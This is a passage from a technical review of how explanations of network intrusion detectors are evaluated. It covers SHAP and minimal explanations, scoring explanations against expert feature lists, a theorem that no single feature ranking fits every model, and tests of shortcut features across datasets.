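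Counting each value separately would avoid the confusion. For HTTP floods, "ECO = 0" would have a rate of 96.4% and "ECO = 1" a rate of 0%. VoTE-XAI already returns each feature with its value, so this needs no extra computation. For continuous features, a researcher could use the intervals between the thresholds in the trees.

### The case for SYN-ACK timing

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani offer evidence that some of the minimal explanations are domain-valid. They point out that SynAck is frequent in SYN floods and SYN scans, and that other researchers recognise the timing of this handshake as a sign of scanning and of handshake abuse. SHAP gave SynAck almost no weight. They argue that SHAP gives more weight to features, such as byte counts, that correlate with attacks but reveal less about their causes.

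The link is plausible. In a normal TCP connection, the client sends a SYN packet, the server answers with a SYN-ACK, and the client completes the handshake with an ACK. A server under a SYN flood may answer late or not at all, and a scan of a closed port gets no SYN-ACK. However, a SYN flood is defined by the missing final ACK, which Argus measures in a separate field, AckDat.

The rates also cast doubt on this reading. SynAck appears in 72% to 94% of the minimal explanations in at least six attack classes, including UDP floods, UDP scans and ICMP floods. These three have no TCP handshake, so their SynAck column can only contain zero or another filler value. For them, the explanation probably means that the flow has no handshake, which is also true of harmless UDP traffic. The model may use SynAck in the same way for SYN scans. Or it may use short delays to recognise the nearby target server,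 which would make SynAck another shortcut.

Looking at the values would help decide between these readings. If the model flags SYN floods because the server answers unusually late, the argument is right for that class. The literature shows only that SynAck can be a sign of an attack, not that this detector uses it as one.

Picking out only the features that make sense will also make almost any long list look valid. SynAck has support in the literature, but the minimal explanations contain Seq, Offset and cs0 (the default service class in the packet header) just as often. Those for SYN scans also usually contain TotBytes, the kind of byte count that the two researchers criticise SHAP for favouring. A fair assessment has to fix the list of expected features first and count mismatches as well as matches.

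### Scoring explanations against an expert list

Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, propose such a count. For each attack class $c$, they define a list $F_c$ of features that security knowledge associates with the attack. If $E$ is the set of the top $k$ features in an explanation, the three scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap F_c|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap F_c|}{|F_c|}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2\,|E \cap F_c|}{|E| + |F_c|}.$$

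Precision is the share of the explanation that is on the list, and recall is the share of the list that is in the explanation. F1 is the Dice score between the two sets. The score for a class is the average over its correctly classified attacks, so the first two can be calculated from the occurrence rates:

$$\text{precision}_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in F_c} r_{j,c}, \qquad \text{recall}_c = \frac{1}{|F_c|}\sum_{j \in F_c} r_{j,c}.$$

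For example, suppose each explanation of a SYN flood contains three features, and SynAck appears in 80% of the explanations and Load in 10%. If the expert list is {SynAck, Load}, precision is 0.30 and recall is 0.45. The explanations could still have a mean pairwise Dice score of 0.81, because almost all of them also contain Seq and sMeanPktSz.

Explanations that align closely with the list must also be consistent with each other. If the list and each explanation contain ten features, and every explanation includes at least nine from the list, then any two explanations share at least eight. But consistent explanations may not align with the list, since they can be identical and contain none of its features.

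Alquliti and colleagues built their lists from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, and D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences. They trained three detectors on CICIDS2017 and explained them with SHAP. The CNN-BiLSTM in the table is a neural network with convolutional and recurrent layers.

| Detector | Precision at $k=5$ | At $k=20$ | At $k=40$ | Recall at $k=5$ | At $k=20$ | At $k=40$ |
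|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Deep neural network | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.82 |

These scores should be compared with chance. Other studies of this dataset used about 80 features. If an expert list contains eight of them, a random explanation has an expected precision of 0.10 for any $k$ and an expected recall of 0.50 at $k = 40$. The random forest's explanations may therefore match the expert list hardly better than random ones. The deep neural network's top five features clearly match it better than chance, although on average only one or two of them are on the list.

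The results vary by attack class, partly because the lists differ in length. Denial-of-service attacks have ten expected features, and the deep neural network's F1 for them peaks at $k = 15$. Port scans have a short list, so recall is already high at $k = 4$. A short list also limits precision, which can't exceed 0.20 at $k = 20$ if there are only four expected features. Infiltration and bot attacks score zero throughout because their lists are empty. Alquliti and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may result from problems with the lists and suggest revising them with feedback from users.

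Experts can't list signs they don't know about, and an empty list is the extreme case of this weakness. A list may also include packets per second when the model uses the closely related bytes per second, and the explanation then loses a point for a difference that hardly matters. A feature can also belong on the list even though the model uses it for a bad reason. Experts might reasonably expect ping indicators for slow-rate attacks that involve pings, and "ECO = 0" would then count as a hit.

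The scores also don't test faithfulness, since a lookup table that returned the expert list for the predicted class would get a perfect score.

### Combining explanations from several models

In *Multi-Viewpoint Evaluation of Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Aggregated and Consensus Metrics* (2025), Alquliti, Karafili and Kang extend the scores to several explanations of the same alert. They train $S$ models on different subsets of the data and explain the alert with each. They then combine the explanations $E^{(1)}, \dots, E^{(S)}$ in two ways:

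$$E^{\text{union}} = \bigcup_{s=1}^{S} E^{(s)}, \qquad E^{\text{consensus}} = \bigcap_{s=1}^{S} E^{(s)}.$$

The union is meant to catch expected features that a single explanation misses, and the consensus to keep the features that deserve the most confidence. In a first trial with two neural networks and only denial-of-service attacks, the union had higher precision and recall than a single explanation.

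The union's recall could not have been lower than either model's, because adding features never lowers recall, but its precision could have been. When the union is more precise than either explanation alone, the features both models chose match the expert list less often than the features only one chose. Suppose the expert list is {SynAck, Load}, one model's explanation is {SynAck, Seq} and the other's is {Load, Seq}. Each explanation has a precision of 0.50. The union has all three features and a precision of 0.67, while the consensus is {Seq}, with a precision of 0.

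In general, if two explanations have the same size and the same number of listed features, their union can have higher precision than either only if their consensus has lower precision. The models must then agree more on the unlisted features than on the listed ones. Alquliti and colleagues gave results only for the union, so it is unclear how well the consensus did.

Consensus between models is also weak protection against shortcuts. Models trained on two subsets of one dataset are likely to learn the same shortcuts, because both subsets come from the same laboratory and contain them.

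### No single ranking fits every model

Models trained on the same data can also disagree about which features matter. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of these disagreements are unavoidable. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, for example its mean absolute SHAP value. They consider three properties of a feature ranking:

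- It is faithful to $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if, for any two features, it places one above the other.

The theorem assumes that, for two features $j$ and $k$, training can produce a model $f$ with $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$ and another model $f'$ with $\varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$. Under this assumption, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to every model.

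To prove this, suppose such a ranking exists. Because it is complete, it places one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it also places $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But $k$ is more important in $f'$, so a ranking that is faithful to $f'$ must place $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking places $k$ first.

The proof doesn't depend on what $\varphi$ measures, so it also covers scores for a single alert or averages over an attack class. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer in the language Lean.

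The assumption holds whenever two features carry interchangeable information and the training algorithm treats them alike. Each is then equally likely to rank higher, so two independently trained models order them differently with probability $2 \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac12 = \frac12$. For one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the order flipped 48% of the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Correlation alone isn't enough for the assumption to hold. If $k$ is a noisy copy of $j$, every model may rank $j$ first, and a single ranking of the two can then have all three properties.

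When two features are correlated, boosted trees such as XGBoost tend to favor whichever one they use first. In a simplified model of boosting, that feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation, which comes to 5.3 times as many at $\rho = 0.9$. The measured ratio was smaller, about 2.5 for trees of depth 10, the maximum depth in the 5G study. That can still be enough to put one of two equally informative features in every top-five list and leave the other out.

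#### Two accurate models with contradictory explanations

The theorem compares different models, whereas within-class consistency is measured across alerts from one model. Each model's explanations can therefore be perfectly consistent even though they contradict the other model's. Suppose a laboratory records 1,000 SYN floods, all with an sTtl of 63 and no final ACK, and 1,000 ordinary TCP connections, all with an sTtl of 64 and a completed handshake.

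| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for an alert | sTtl is below 64 | The final ACK is missing |
| Accuracy in the laboratory | 100% | 100% |
| Minimal explanation of every flood | {sTtl} | {AckDat} |
| Mean Dice score within the class | 1 | 1 |
| Floods detected if the attacker's sTtl is 64 | 0% | 100% |

The two models give the same answer for every recorded flow, and both sets of explanations are faithful. Yet the two sets share no features, so the Dice score between them is 0. Only model B has learned how a SYN flood works, but neither accuracy nor consistency shows this. The difference appears only when an attacker uses another device.

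Retraining may not reveal the shortcut either. If the training software breaks ties at random, some runs will produce model A and others model B, which would at least alert the researcher to the choice between them. If it always picks the first suitable column, every run could produce model A, and the shortcut would look stable. A shortcut that predicts the label better than any real sign will also persist through retraining. For example, Seq and sTtl kept the first two places in the retrained 5G decision trees of Subasi and colleagues, but given what these columns probably record, their stable ranking is not good evidence that the trees learned real signs of the attacks.

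Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over many models and accepting a tie between features that are equally important on average. They advise using at least $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the average difference between two features' scores and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies from model to model. If $\sigma$ is three times $\Delta$, at least 25 models are needed. If $\Delta$ is zero, no number of models is enough to rank the two features, and a tie is the correct answer.

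Averaging over runs makes the ranking stable, but the averaged ranking describes what models of this kind tend to learn. An analyst who wants to know why a particular detector raised an alert needs the explanation for that detector. Averaging also can't identify which feature is the shortcut. If half the runs produced model A and half model B, sTtl and AckDat would tie.

### Testing the features on another dataset

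A shortcut that comes from one laboratory should stop working in another. In *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kılıç and Şengül (2026) trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on CICIDS2017 and tested them, without retraining, on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

Within the first dataset, the macro-F1 score, which gives every class equal weight, reached 0.994. The SHAP rankings were also stable. The random forest had the same top 20 features whether the researchers explained 400 flows or 10,000, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.991. On the second dataset, macro-F1 fell to 0.127 for the random forest and 0.119 for XGBoost. Accuracy was still about 83%, mainly because most of the traffic was harmless and the models labelled most flows harmless.

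| Features used by the random forest | Macro-F1 on the second dataset |
|---|---|
| All 80 | 0.127 |
| Top 20 by SHAP | 0.166 |
| Top 20 by SHAP, without port numbers | 0.208 |
| 20 chosen by hand | 0.122 |

Port numbers ranked high in SHAP, but the forest did better on the new data without them. Kılıç and Şengül suggest that ports partly encode which services ran in the first network. If so, ports are plausibly a shortcut that appeared consistently in the explanations. However, some port numbers were missing from the second dataset, and the researchers filled the gaps with zeros, so removing the ports may have helped partly because it removed these false values. The score was also poor without ports, so they were at most a small part of the problem.

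The stability that Kılıç and Şengül measured also differs from within-class consistency, because they averaged SHAP scores over a balanced sample of all classes and compared the averages. Their result still shows that a feature ranking can be almost perfectly reproducible within one dataset while the model behind it fails on another.

Martins and colleagues compare features by class across datasets. Their Cross-Dataset Stability score uses the relevance $w$ of feature $j$ for each attack class $c$ that two datasets $d_1$ and $d_2$ share:

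$$\mathrm{CDS}(j) = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \bigl|w_{j,d_1}^{(c)} - w_{j,d_2}^{(c)}\bigr|}{\sum_c \bigl(w_{j,d_1}^{(c)} + w_{j,d_2}^{(c)}\bigr)}.$$

The score is 1 if the feature is equally relevant to each class in both datasets, and 0 if it is never relevant to the same class in both. They applied the score to CICIDS2017 and to versions of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and UNSW-NB15.

| Feature | Cross-Dataset Stability |
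|---|---|
| Maximum packet length | 0.94 |
| Destination port | 0.91 |
| Bytes sent by the target | 0.88 |
| TCP flags | 0.65 |
| Minimum packet length | 0.37 |
| Flow duration | 0.35 |

These relevance scores measure how well a feature predicts each class in the data, without using a detector or an explanation. The same formula also works with occurrence rates, which a researcher would get by training a separate detector on each dataset and explaining its alerts with the same method and the same $k$. If Seq had a rate of 1.0 for SYN floods in one dataset and 0.1 in another, its score for that class would be $1 - 0.9/1.1 = 0.18$.

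Flow duration may be a real sign of a slow-rate attack and still vary between datasets because the attackers used different tools or settings, so a low score doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut.

A high consistency score does not rule out an explanation that is wrong about the attack. Destination port scores 0.91, yet Martins and colleagues warn that ports often identify the service under attack rather than the attack. If several laboratories aim their password-guessing attacks at the usual port for remote logins, the port will predict those attacks in all of their datasets. A model that relies on it may still miss the same attack on a server that uses another port. Consistency across datasets is also weaker evidence when the datasets have a common origin. CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 both come from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, whose researchers extracted the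 features with the same software.

For 5G-NIDD, a first step would be to train a detector on the recordings from one of its two base stations and test it on those from the other. This could expose a detector that relies on record numbers, if the numbering differs between the recordings. It probably wouldn't expose one that relies on sTtl, because Samarakoon and colleagues used the same kinds of attacking computer, modem and phone throughout. Testing whether a detector relies on sTtl requires new recordings, with some attacks launched from phones and some harmless traffic sent through the modems.
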